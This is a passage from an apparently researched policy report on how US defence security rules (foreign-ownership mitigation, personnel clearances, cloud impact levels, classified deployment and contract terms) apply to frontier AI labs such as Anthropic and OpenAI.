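| 2 | Its own stakes of 10% or more in foreign businesses | Yes, the London subsidiary |
| 3 | Foreign directors or managers | Yes, the Canadian director |
| 4 | Any foreign power to control appointments or decisions, used or not | No, because the fund has no veto and the Canadian has one vote in seven |
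| 5 | Contracts and other arrangements with foreign persons | Yes, with customers and suppliers abroad |
| 6 | Debts and obligations to foreign persons | Yes, because the lender is the US subsidiary of a Japanese bank |
| 7 | 5% or more of income from one foreign source, or 15% from all of them | Yes, 30% in total, although no customer provides more than 2% |
| 8 | Managers or directors who also hold positions with foreign persons | Yes, the Canadian also sits on the board of a Toronto company |
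| 9 | Any other way that foreigners could influence the company | No |

Larkfield answers yes to seven of the nine questions. A yes leads to further review, not automatic refusal, and many American software companies with overseas customers would also answer yes to several of them. Larkfield must attach its shareholder agreements, a list of its owners and a chart of its corporate structure. It can summarise its small overseas customers by country, but must name every foreign supplier whose products or services it uses in government work.

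The fund's contract matters more than the size of its stake. If the fund had a veto over Larkfield's budget, for example, the answer to question 4 would be yes, and DCSA would be assessing a shareholder with real power over the company. The loan could raise a similar problem if its terms let the bank take control after a default.

In this invented example, DCSA would probably accept a board resolution about the fund. Larkfield could formally exclude the Canadian director from classified information. DCSA might still ask for more because a foreign government owns the fund.

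### What the remedies do to the board

DCSA has several ways of limiting foreign influence over a company. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, ranks the measures for foreign ownership from least to most intrusive: board resolutions, security control agreements, special security agreements, and then voting trusts and proxy agreements. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* explains when the agency uses each one.

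| Remedy | When DCSA may use it | Change to the board | What the foreign owner keeps | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign owner cannot elect a director | None | Its shares and votes | No added limit |
| Security control agreement | The foreign owner has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | At least one cleared outside director joins | Its votes and its seat | No added limit |
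| Special security agreement | The foreign owner effectively controls the company | Three cleared outside directors join, alongside one or two directors for the owner | A voice in running the business, without a majority | Top secret and other highly sensitive information may need a special government finding |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The foreign owner effectively controls the company | Three approved US citizens join and exercise the owner's votes | The financial benefit, and approval of a few major transactions | No added limit |

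A board resolution barely affects how the company runs. The board names the foreign shareholder, certifies that the shareholder will have no access to classified information, and confirms every year that the arrangement still works. DCSA gives the example of a British investor with 10% of the votes and no right to a board seat.

A security control agreement requires the cleared company to add an outside director to its board. The director must be a US citizen living in the United States who has never been involved with the company or its foreign owner. DCSA must approve the director, according to slides on the website of NDIA, a defence industry association. As an example of a foreign owner under such an agreement, DCSA describes a Danish company with 25% of the votes and the right to appoint a director.

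The company must also create a government security committee, a permanent board committee of outside directors and cleared executives. Its chair must agree before management appoints or replaces the facility security officer, and DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year. The full board still decides which products to build and how much to spend on them.

Under a special security agreement, the outside directors also outnumber those who represent the foreign owner, so the owner can argue for a business strategy but cannot impose one through its own directors. Before a company with this kind of agreement can do top-secret work, the government may have to find that giving it access is consistent with the national interest. A lab might therefore be able to work on a secret network while it waits for permission to work on a top-secret one.

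A proxy agreement goes furthest in separating the owner from the company. Three US citizens approved by DCSA cast the foreign owner's votes and can run the company without consulting the owner. The owner must still approve a sale of the company's main assets, a merger, a pledge of its shares or assets, dissolution or a bankruptcy filing. A voting trust works much the same way, except that the owner also transfers legal title to its shares. The owner gives up nearly all control, but the company can then compete for any classified contract.

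The agreements also affect daily business, since a company may need DCSA's approval for plans to separate its email and networks from the owner's, control visits, and restrict what non-US employees can see. DCSA can also address foreign ties other than ownership, for example by having a company change a loan agreement or reduce its foreign income. Reducing foreign income would be a heavy burden for a lab that sells to consumers worldwide.

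### How close this comes to control

The proxy agreement comes closest to government control without ownership. Officials approve the people who will run the company, review their work every year and can end its classified business if the arrangement fails. According to a 2020 copy of DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must act in the company's best interests while respecting US national security concerns. A proxy holder would have to consider both before approving a risky foreign partnership.

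Even so, the votes go to private citizens, and the government cannot tell them how to vote on a product launch or a research budget. A proxy agreement also takes power only from the foreign owner. If American founders and investors control a lab and a foreign fund holds 6%, DCSA has little reason to transfer anybody's votes. The remedies protect classified information from foreign owners and would be a poor way for officials to take charge of an American-controlled lab.

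DCSA has wide discretion over the conditions because the rule lets the government impose any security measure it believes necessary to protect classified information and work. A company can dispute a foreign-ownership finding through DCSA's appeal channels, but if it cannot agree on a remedy, its clearance becomes invalid. The company then cannot bid for new classified contracts and can continue existing ones only if the customer agrees.

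The larger effect on labs may be how they raise money. Giving a foreign investor a board seat can mean that a company needs a security control agreement, which adds a director and a permanent committee, instead of a simple board resolution. A lab that expects to seek classified work has a reason to offer foreign funds shares without board seats or vetoes. That changes the governance of the whole company, including the part that never sells to the government, although many founders want to keep investors off the board anyway.

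### Foreign money in the leading labs

The three best-known American labs with defence business have all taken foreign investment. MGX, a technology fund backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, announced at the end of December 2025 that it held about 11% of OpenAI, more than twice the 5% threshold on the May 2025 form. Going by DCSA's examples, a company with a foreign holder of that size would need a resolution if the holder had no right to a board seat, and a security control agreement if it did.

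A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares in 2024 when the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its stake. Anthropic's announcement of its September 2025 funding round listed the Qatar Investment Authority and GIC, Singapore's sovereign fund, among the investors but did not give the size of their stakes.

xAI named MGX and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Oman as investors in its December 2024 round. SpaceX then bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Former xAI shareholders therefore received about a fifth of the combined company, and a foreign fund would have needed about a quarter of xAI to end up with 5%. The merger probably moved most of xAI's foreign investors below the 5% threshold, unless their shares formed a separate class. SpaceX may also have had foreign owners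 before the merger. ProPublica reported in October 2025 that a longtime SpaceX investor had testified that Chinese investors held SpaceX shares directly.

In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42, an Emirati AI company that was then a partner of OpenAI and later helped found MGX. The request concerned G42's ties to China, not facility clearances.

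There is no public account of how DCSA assessed the foreign investors in any of the three labs, or of any mitigation agreement that resulted. The court mentions neither when it describes Anthropic's clearance. The lack of a public record is only weak evidence that there was no assessment or agreement, because a completed disclosure form is controlled information and the government will withhold it from freedom-of-information requests where the law allows. DCSA did clear Anthropic despite its foreign investment. It may have accepted a board resolution or found that the investors' stakes gave them no real power.

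### Keeping the rules away from the parent company

A lab can limit the effect of these rules by putting its classified work in a subsidiary. DCSA processes a parent company and its subsidiary separately. If the subsidiary does all the classified work, the government may exclude the parent from classified information instead of clearing it, according to the federal rules reproduced on CustomsMobile, a regulatory reference site. The subsidiary would have its own cleared officials and security procedures, while the parent's board would operate largely as before.

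Holding the clearance in a subsidiary only partly shields the parent from review. The government must still consider any information that bears on the risk, and its foreign-ownership test covers every company up to the ultimate parent. A fund that could control the parent would therefore remain a problem for the subsidiary. The separation also creates a practical problem for an AI lab, because the researchers who trained a model may work for the parent and be unable to see what happened if it fails on a classified network.

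A lab can also let a cleared contractor handle the classified work. If it supplies a model to a company such as Palantir and its own staff never see classified information, it does not need a facility clearance for that work. But a lab that signs as the prime contractor and subcontracts the classified part needs a clearance at least as high as the subcontractor's, even if none of its own employees will have access. Anthropic used partners and also obtained a clearance, which suggests that working through partners was not enough for all the work it wanted to do.

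The Defense Department may make both options less useful. In May it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that would extend foreign-ownership disclosure to contracts worth more than $5 million, whether or not the work is classified. Contracting officers could not award or extend such a contract unless DCSA's system listed the company as eligible. If officials found a foreign-ownership risk that could be reduced, the company would have 90 days after the award to put a remedy in place. The rule would also require subcontractors to disclose their owners.

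The department's proposal would exempt commercial products and services unless a senior official decided that a contract involved a national security risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. Labs mostly sell commercial services, so their exposure would depend on how that official used the power. The department had not chosen the official when it published the proposal, and public comment closed on 6 July 2026. If the official found such a risk in the contracts for the chatbots on GenAI.mil, a lab with no classified work could have to disclose its foreign investors and accept a remedy before the department renewed its contract.

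## Clearing the people who run the system

After clearing a lab and its owners, the government still has to decide which engineers may log in to the system. The Defense Department applies two tests, nationality and a background investigation, and both become stricter as the data become more sensitive. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets out the tests in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), which a cloud service must satisfy to obtain an impact level. They apply mainly to the host's staff when a lab uses a host cloud, and to the lab's own staff when it runs the service itself.

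### Who may work at each level

Section 5.5.2 of the guide covers people with access to the systems that hold the department's data, as well as people who read the data, so an engineer who reconfigures a storage system needs to qualify even if she never opens a file. The "US persons" who qualify at levels 4 and 5 include green-card holders, refugees and people granted asylum, but not researchers on work visas. At level 6 only citizens qualify.

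| Impact level | Who may have access | Minimum investigation in the January 2025 guide | Baseline since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (public and other uncontrolled information) | Anyone, including foreign persons | Tier 1 | No change reported |
| 4 | US citizens, nationals and US persons | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| 5 | US citizens, nationals and US persons | Tier 2, or Tier 4 for people with access to customer data | Tier 3 |
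| 6 (secret) | US citizens | Tier 3 and a secret clearance, or Tier 5 for positions with government-wide impact | Tier 3 and eligibility for classified access |

The tiers are standard federal background investigations. Tiers 2 and 4 are for positions of public trust, which don't involve classified information. Tier 3 supports a secret clearance and Tier 5 a top-secret one. A provider at level 6 also needs at least five people with a Tier 5 investigation who can meet officials to discuss sensitive matters. Cleaners and repair workers who have no electronic access can enter the server rooms with an escort. The guide covers information only up to the secret level, and the department's other policies govern anything higher.

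The last column of the table comes from InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a consultancy's account of the version that DISA issued on 30 June 2026. According to InfusionPoints, the new version treats everyone with access to the system as an administrator, which could include developers, analysts, outside vendors and on-call staff. A provider whose staff don't meet the requirements can record the gap in a remediation plan and agree interim access with the authorizing official. InfusionPoints sells readiness reviews, so it has an interest in making the change sound urgent, but it quotes the sentence about administrators directly. It reports no new nationality rule at levels 4 and 5, so green-card holders should still qualify there.

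Civilian agencies have more freedom. DISA's guide quotes FedRAMP contract language that makes each agency responsible for screening a provider's staff. The agency can investigate them itself or accept another agency's investigation.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department clouds. The engineers did not meet the department's nationality rule, so Microsoft had "digital escorts", US personnel with security clearances, supervise them. Many escorts were former soldiers, and ProPublica found that they often lacked the skill to tell whether an engineer's work was harmless.

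The arrangement had passed accreditation. In February 2025, Microsoft submitted a 125-page security plan to DISA, which reviewed and accepted it. The plan, which ProPublica obtained, described escorted access in a few paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through. It said that a screened operator accompanied any "non-screened personnel" who needed access. It did not mention China, or disclose that these people included foreigners working abroad and that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company.

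Microsoft says it disclosed the practice and the government approved it. Kratos, the outside assessor that Microsoft hired and paid, had seen demonstrations of the escort process, but Microsoft had not shown it directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee told ProPublica that Microsoft was paying for the outcome it wanted, which Kratos vehemently denied. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, blamed officials for not asking the right question. He has a point, because the phrase "non-screened personnel" should have made a careful reader ask who they were. But reviewers can only assess what the plan contains, and Microsoft left out the most important fact.

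The story ran on a Tuesday, and by Friday Microsoft had announced it would no longer use China-based engineers on the Defense Department's clouds, according to Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*, which summarises a ProPublica podcast. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that foreign engineers from any country should never have access to the department's systems, ProPublica reported.

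The department's formal response was slower and less sweeping than Hegseth's post. In August he announced a letter of concern to Microsoft, an investigation into the China-based engineers, and a new outside audit. According to ProPublica, a letter of concern is milder than a cure notice, which can lead to the end of a contract. Microsoft also had engineers in India and the European Union working on the department's clouds, and the department said escorted foreigners might still be an acceptable risk for some infrastructure work, depending on their country. In September it updated the guide to allow only people from "non-adversarial countries" to work on its clouds and to require that their escorts understand the technology. ProPublica reports that providers also had to log each escorted worker's country of origin and the commands carried out.

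Congress then put the ban into law in the annual defence policy act, which the President signed on 18 December 2025 (White House, *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law*, 2025). According to ProPublica, the act requires the defence secretary to block direct and indirect access to the department's clouds by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also requires him to brief Congress on the changes by June 2026 and once a year for three years after that. When the act became law, the department did not respond to ProPublica's questions about the status of its investigation and audit.

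Accounts of the act disagree about whether it bars people by location or by citizenship. ProPublica says the ban covers people based in the four countries, and Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) says it covers people physically located in certain nations. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), an analysis for contractors written days before the signing, says the ban is in section 1692 and applies to citizens of those countries even if a US citizen supervises them. An earlier House version, proposed in Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), also used citizenship. A Chinese citizen living in San Francisco with a green card could work at levels 4 and 5 if the test is location, but not if it is citizenship.

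The ban on indirect access could also affect what a lab learns from its military customers. GovWin says the ban extends to receiving information from the cloud, and Stefanik's draft listed system configurations, performance metrics and access logs. If the act works like the draft, a lab could not let a researcher in a barred group read error reports from a military deployment, even if the researcher worked in California.

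The June 2026 guide appears to have ended escorted electronic access as a routine way round the rules. According to InfusionPoints, escorting now covers only physical access by people such as cleaners, and anyone who can log in, run commands or give technical support must meet the personnel requirement. If that reading is right, the guide closed the gap about 11 months after ProPublica's story.

ProPublica found that Microsoft had used a similar arrangement in its cloud for civilian agencies, whose customers included the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Microsoft suggested that it would stop using China-based engineers for that cloud too. None of these changes required Microsoft to stop employing engineers in China for its commercial products.

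### How labs staff classified work

Labs have published little about who supports their models on classified networks. The clearest statement came from OpenAI on 28 February 2026, the day after it announced a deal to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), OpenAI said that employees with US security clearances would work with government personnel, which it presented as one way of keeping control over safety. It said other developers had relied on usage policies. The article does not give the number of cleared employees or describe what they can see or whether they can stop a use they object to.

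If the host's cleared administrators run the servers, the lab's cleared engineers would mostly adapt the model to the customer's work and investigate its failures. Colleagues without clearances could help with a failure only if someone reproduced it with unclassified material. This can work well when the model mishandles a type of document, because an engineer can write an unclassified example, but it is much harder when the fault appears only with the classified data.

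Having cleared employees doesn't automatically let a lab see how the government uses its model. Anthropic had a facility clearance and still could not see how the Defense Department used Claude. OpenAI's arrangement may let it see more, but the arrangement relies on employees whose access the government can end. Those employees are therefore a weaker check on the government than a technical limit that OpenAI controls.

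### A team of 100 engineers

A hypothetical lab employs 100 engineers: 60 US citizens, 15 green card holders and 25 people on work visas. Ten of the citizens decline to be investigated because they don't want the government looking into their finances and relationships. Everyone else passes.

The example assumes five months for a Tier 3 investigation and eight for a Tier 5, which are not official figures. Real waiting times vary by quarter and by case, and an applicant with relatives abroad may wait much longer.

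| Level | Engineers who meet the nationality rule | Engineers available after investigation | When, if the lab already has a facility clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | Now, assuming basic checks are complete |
| 4 and 5 | 75 | 65 | After five months, or sooner with interim access |
| 6 | 60 | 50 | After five months |
| Top secret | 60 | 50 | After eight months |

Unlike levels 4 and 5, level 6 requires a facility clearance, or at least a demonstrated ability to get one. If the lab started from nothing and its facility clearance took 18 months, as Anthropic's did, the 50 engineers would be ready for level 6 after about 23 months.

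In practice the lab would clear far fewer than 50, because federal rules allow contractors to request clearances only for people whose work requires them, and forbid building up a reserve. Suppose the contract justifies 12. If each works 40 hours a week with no holidays, an average of fewer than three will be on duty at any time. A problem at night might therefore have to wait until morning for an engineer who is cleared to fix it, even if the lab employs dozens who understand the model.

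Few of the 40 non-citizens could join soon. A green-card holder can usually apply for citizenship after five years, or three if married to a citizen, and would then need an investigation. The engineers on visas would first need green cards, which can take many years to get for people born in India or China. The government can occasionally give a non-citizen limited access to classified information, but DISA's guide requires citizenship at level 6.

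### Why a clearance is a strong lever

The government has more power over a cleared engineer than an ordinary customer has over a supplier's employee. An engineer with a clearance must report foreign travel and close relationships with foreign nationals, and continuous vetting can alert the agency to an arrest or a large debt. If officials decide the engineer is a risk, they end the engineer's access, and the employer cannot overrule them.

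Courts rarely review the merits of that decision. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in Department of the Navy v. Egan. Thomas Egan lost his job at a Navy submarine facility because the Navy refused him a clearance, citing past convictions and a drinking problem. The Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could check whether his job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the Navy was right to refuse. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one means predicting how someone will behave, which the executive branch is better placed to do.

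Contractors' employees, including those at a lab, normally receive written reasons when a clearance is denied or revoked, and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge in the Defense Department. Courts can also hear some constitutional claims. In Webster v. Doe (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue his claim that the agency had violated the Constitution by firing him for being gay. A court may therefore hear a claim from an engineer who believes that an agency revoked a clearance as punishment for a political opinion, but the engineer would have to prove the motive, and the evidence might be classified.

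Officials can also use clearances against an employer. In April 2025 the President ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The company said fewer than ten employees held clearances and it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later. The President also ordered the suspension of clearances at several law firms. Trial judges struck those orders down as unconstitutional, and the government appealed. Courts may therefore protect a lab from open retaliation better than they protect an individual engineer from an unexplained judgement that he or she is a security risk.

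Because a frontier lab has a commercial business, it can move an engineer whose clearance is suspended to its public products the next day, whereas a shipyard may have no other work for such an engineer. Suspensions are a much greater risk to the lab's classified contract, since losing three of 12 cleared engineers could leave too few to support it.

### Hiring and the cost of the rules

There is no public evidence that a frontier lab has changed its general hiring, moved an office or restricted employees' access to its commercial systems because of these rules. OpenAI must have hired or cleared some people for its classified work, but that isn't evidence about how it fills its other jobs. Microsoft's change is well documented, but it made the change as a cloud provider and only for government systems. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a lab that quietly preferred citizens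 for some posts would have little reason to publicise it.

Employment law also discourages a lab from applying the nationality rules to everyone. US employers generally cannot reject citizens, recent green-card holders, refugees or people with asylum because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, for allegedly discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs. The department dropped the case in 2025. The law doesn't protect people on work visas as fully, so a lab can more easily stop sponsoring visas than turn away green-card holders.

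DISA's guide exempts commercial providers at levels 2 to 5 from the Defense Department's training and certification rules for security staff. The guide's stated reason is that trying to change how a company with other customers hires and trains people would be too complicated. But the June 2026 baseline extends background investigations to more of a provider's workforce.

The security case for these rules is strongest for people who administer the system. An administrator may be able to copy data or switch off a safeguard, and Chinese law gives officials broad powers to demand information from anyone within their reach. Supervision also does little good when the supervisor understands less than the person being watched, as happened with the digital escorts. Excluding engineers in allied countries is harder to justify. The September 2025 rules would have let some of them keep working under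 qualified escorts with detailed logs, which looks like a reasonable compromise for work that doesn't expose data. Citizenship is also an imperfect guide to loyalty. Robert Hanssen, an American, spied for Moscow while working for the FBI.

InfusionPoints supports the aim of the June rules but wants a longer transition, because companies cannot control how quickly the government investigates people or sponsors clearances. It warns that the department could otherwise lose qualified cloud services and slow its own adoption of new tools. The concern seems to apply to AI labs too, since a shortage of eligible engineers would delay repairs to the government's copy of a model but not to the commercial version.

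For now, labs that depend on foreign researchers can mostly cope with the rules, because they apply to people with access to the government's system. The authorization boundary normally leaves out the training cluster, so a researcher on a visa can help train a model that later runs on a secret network. If officials decided that the risk of tampering during training justified applying the level 6 rule to the training cluster too, the hypothetical lab would have to take 40 of its 100 engineers off the model it sells to everyone.

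## Putting a model on a classified network

Even when a lab has a facility clearance and cleared engineers, somebody must still move its model onto the secret network, and an official must approve the system that runs it. The rules for doing this are mostly public at the secret level but mostly not public above it.

### From sponsor to approval

The Defense Department does much of its secret work on SIPRNet, a network kept apart from the public internet. A model gets there because a programme inside the department wants it. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) calls the programme manager who sets up a cloud service the "mission owner". A lab needs a customer like this early at level 6, which covers secret data, because DISA allows only companies under contract to the department or another federal agency to provide services there. FedRAMP's sponsor-free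 route doesn't extend to secret work.

The service also needs machines the provider uses for nothing else. DISA expects them to closely copy the provider's commercial cloud but be entirely separate from it. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, a level 6 cloud connects only to SIPRNet, and customers outside the federal government must be on physically separate hardware. Military and civilian agencies can share hardware if software keeps them apart. Microsoft's Azure Government Secret has level 6 approval, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its Secret Region does too. A lab without a host would have to build an isolated data centre, so using a host is the obvious choice.

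The host's approval does not automatically cover the lab's software. If a lab runs its own chat service in Amazon's Secret Region, the service inherits Amazon's controls but still needs its own provisional authorization. If a contractor such as Palantir builds the model into its software, the contractor seeks approval for the whole product, and the lab may not need its own. Either way, DISA can revoke a service's authorization when the cloud beneath it loses an authorization.

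Next, the lab hands over the weights. It can't install them remotely because the network isn't connected to the internet. No lab has published how it makes the transfer, but large files usually move onto secret networks on approved disks or through one-way gateways, which let data in but not out. Staff check the file for malicious code and use a cryptographic fingerprint to confirm that it arrived intact. If the department later adapts the model using secret data, it would normally have to treat the adapted weights as secret too, so the lab's uncleared researchers might be unable to examine them.

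The department and the host test the model before anyone uses it for real work. DISA assesses the service against the old FedRAMP High baseline, with extra controls for national security systems and classified information. The mission owner's authorizing official then authorizes the particular use. A single authorization can cover every command if the department offers the service to everyone.

| Step | Who decides | What the lab can refuse |
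|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship and contract | A programme in the department | The contract, or particular terms in it |
| Hosting | DISA, for the cloud service | To offer its model through that host |
| Transfer of the weights | The lab and the host | To hand over a copy at all |
| Testing | The department and the host | Changes to the model that testers ask for |
| Approval for operational use | The authorizing official | Nothing, because the official accepts the risk for the department |

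The department's leaders want accreditation to go faster. In the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed authorizations to operate among the "blockers" to remove. He created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". DISA's guide is department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it, but it couldn't waive Congress's ban on people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The department has not published a list of waivers, so outsiders can't tell how closely any classified AI system follows the guide.

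### What is public about level 7

Level 7 is loosely defined. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a "semi-official term". DefenseScoop associates it with top-secret, highly sensitive or critical national security information, while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* mentions only highly restricted data. DISA's two cloud guides stop at secret and refer anyone with a more sensitive mission to the department's other policies. An earlier guide had a section on cloud services above secret, but DISA deleted it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*.

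Some of the related rules are public, including those on clearances and foreign ownership. Intelligence agencies follow a published directive, ICD 503, under which an authorizing official accepts the risk of a system much as a civilian official does. But there is no public checklist for level 7 and no public register of the models approved for it. When a company or the department announces a model for level 7, outsiders can't check which network the announcement refers to, who authorized the model, or whether anyone has started using it.

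### Claude Gov after delivery

Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, is the only one whose behaviour after delivery has come out in court. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude would run in Palantir's level 6 environment on Amazon's cloud. Scientific American reports that Anthropic was the first AI company to clear the Defense Department's hurdles for classified use, late that year. Anthropic made Claude Gov public in June 2025, three months after the department began using it through partners, telling The Washington Times (2025) and other outlets that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using it.

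In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation as examples of Claude's work. *Scientific American* describes Claude as sitting on top of existing software in tightly controlled parts of the classified environment, with no connection that would let it launch a weapon.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before it goes onto a classified network. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests, and only responds to requests and feedback. This testing goes further than the civilian process, in which security assessors don't look at a model's answers.

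Anthropic's role in the deployment then ends. The model doesn't learn from use or change on its own. Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or read the department's prompts. It also can't send a patch as an ordinary software company would, because changing Claude means training another model, which the department would test and decide whether to install.

The commercial version of Claude has three protections: its training, software that can detect and sometimes stop harmful requests as they happen, and a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the software is only the passive monitoring tool described earlier. The usage policy was also looser, and by January 2026 it allowed the department's partners to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance remained, but only as contract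 terms.

Most of these facts come from Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in showing that the company could not sabotage a military system. They are still good evidence because the government had access to the system and a strong reason to contradict him, but it produced nothing against his account and stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use.

An unenforceable limit can still matter. Officials who ignored the bans would be breaching a contract, and the partner that supplied the software might be too. Anthropic might also hear of a use indirectly. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in an operation while talking to a software vendor. He described no attempt by the company to stop it, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection. Hearing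 about a use this way is much less than monitoring, but it shows why the department might have cared about the opinions of a supplier that couldn't see how its model was used.

### The any-lawful-use clause

Hegseth's January strategy turned the government's preference for unrestricted use into a general rule. He directed the under secretary for acquisition to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wrote that the department must use models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications.

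The clause is a condition of sale rather than a security requirement. Hegseth assigned it to the department's head of acquisition, while DISA and the chief information officer are responsible for cloud security. Anthropic's history is stronger evidence, because the company got its facility clearance, and Claude its security approvals, while the contract terms banned some lawful uses. If the bans had broken a security control, one of those reviews should have caught it. The department later argued that such terms were a supply-chain risk, but the court rejected that argument.

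In practice, a lab has to both accept the clause and meet the security rules, because the department can withhold the contract that a level 6 service depends on, just as it made accepting the clause a condition of joining GenAI.mil.

The department defends the clause by arguing that elected leaders and their officers decide how to fight, and a supplier shouldn't have a veto. An aircraft maker doesn't normally tell the Air Force which missions to fly. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders also said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a ban. The practical worry is that no commander would want to depend on a phone call in the middle of an operation. A ban with exceptions granted by phone is arguably worse for the military than a firm ban it can plan around.

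Amodei told the department that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can achieve in ways that existing law doesn't address. Agencies can legally buy many kinds of personal data, and a model could combine them into detailed profiles of a great many people. He also argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, which its maker is well placed to judge.

"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because some of the best-known restraints are department policies rather than laws. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the secretary can revise it. In a memorandum of 5 June, the President ordered a revision within 90 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). A lab that accepts any lawful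 use, relying on today's directive, may find that the same terms permit more a year later.

### OpenAI's February agreement

OpenAI accepted the clause letting the department use its system "for all lawful purposes" and tried to keep its own limits on use by other means. It announced its deal for classified networks on 27 February 2026, hours after the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, quotes the clause and lists three uses that the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

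OpenAI relies mainly on how it delivers the model, which runs only in the cloud and never on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI operates and can update the "safety stack", the software that checks how people use the model. It says it has full discretion over that software and will not supply a model without safety training. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part. If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, the company keeps a kind of technical control over use that Anthropic didn't have.

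The contract's limits are narrower than OpenAI's summary of them. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That adds little to the rules the department already had to follow. Bloomberg Government similarly pointed out that chief executive Sam Altman's announcement promised human responsibility for the use of force, which is weaker than Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons.

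OpenAI also says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. The published passages support this only in part. They include a date for Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment, but the sentence on human control has no date. An unpublished part of the contract may settle the point.

The surveillance terms changed within days. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring under some constraint. On 2 March, OpenAI published new language that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. This is an improvement because it covers the purchased data that worried Anthropic. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" would still leave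 room for disputes over Americans' information that an agency collects while looking for something else. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA wouldn't use the service without a new agreement, but this promise isn't in the two clauses OpenAI quoted.

The cloud-only rule is also a weaker safeguard than OpenAI claims. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. But a weapon with a data link could take instructions from a distant server, and Bloomberg notes that cloud networks could run automated decision systems. The better argument for the cloud is that it makes a system easier to cut off. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI's models will turn spoken commands into digital instructions in a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, which the company considers consistent with its policy. The model would pass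 on a person's order without choosing the target, and OpenAI's rules seem to allow a good deal of such weapons work.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". As a competitor who had just lost the business, he had reason to criticize it, and OpenAI had as much reason to praise its own deal. Neither has shown outsiders how the safeguards perform on a classified network.

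Crowell & Moring reports that the President's June memorandum requires contract clauses ensuring that no company can prevent the use of an AI system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it. OpenAI runs software that can refuse requests, which looks like the capability the memorandum is meant to remove. Claude Gov already met the technical requirement, since Anthropic could not do any of these things to it. If the department applies the memorandum strictly to OpenAI, OpenAI's position would resemble Anthropic's, with limits that exist mainly on paper. There is no public sign yet of how the department has applied it.

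### Eight companies in May

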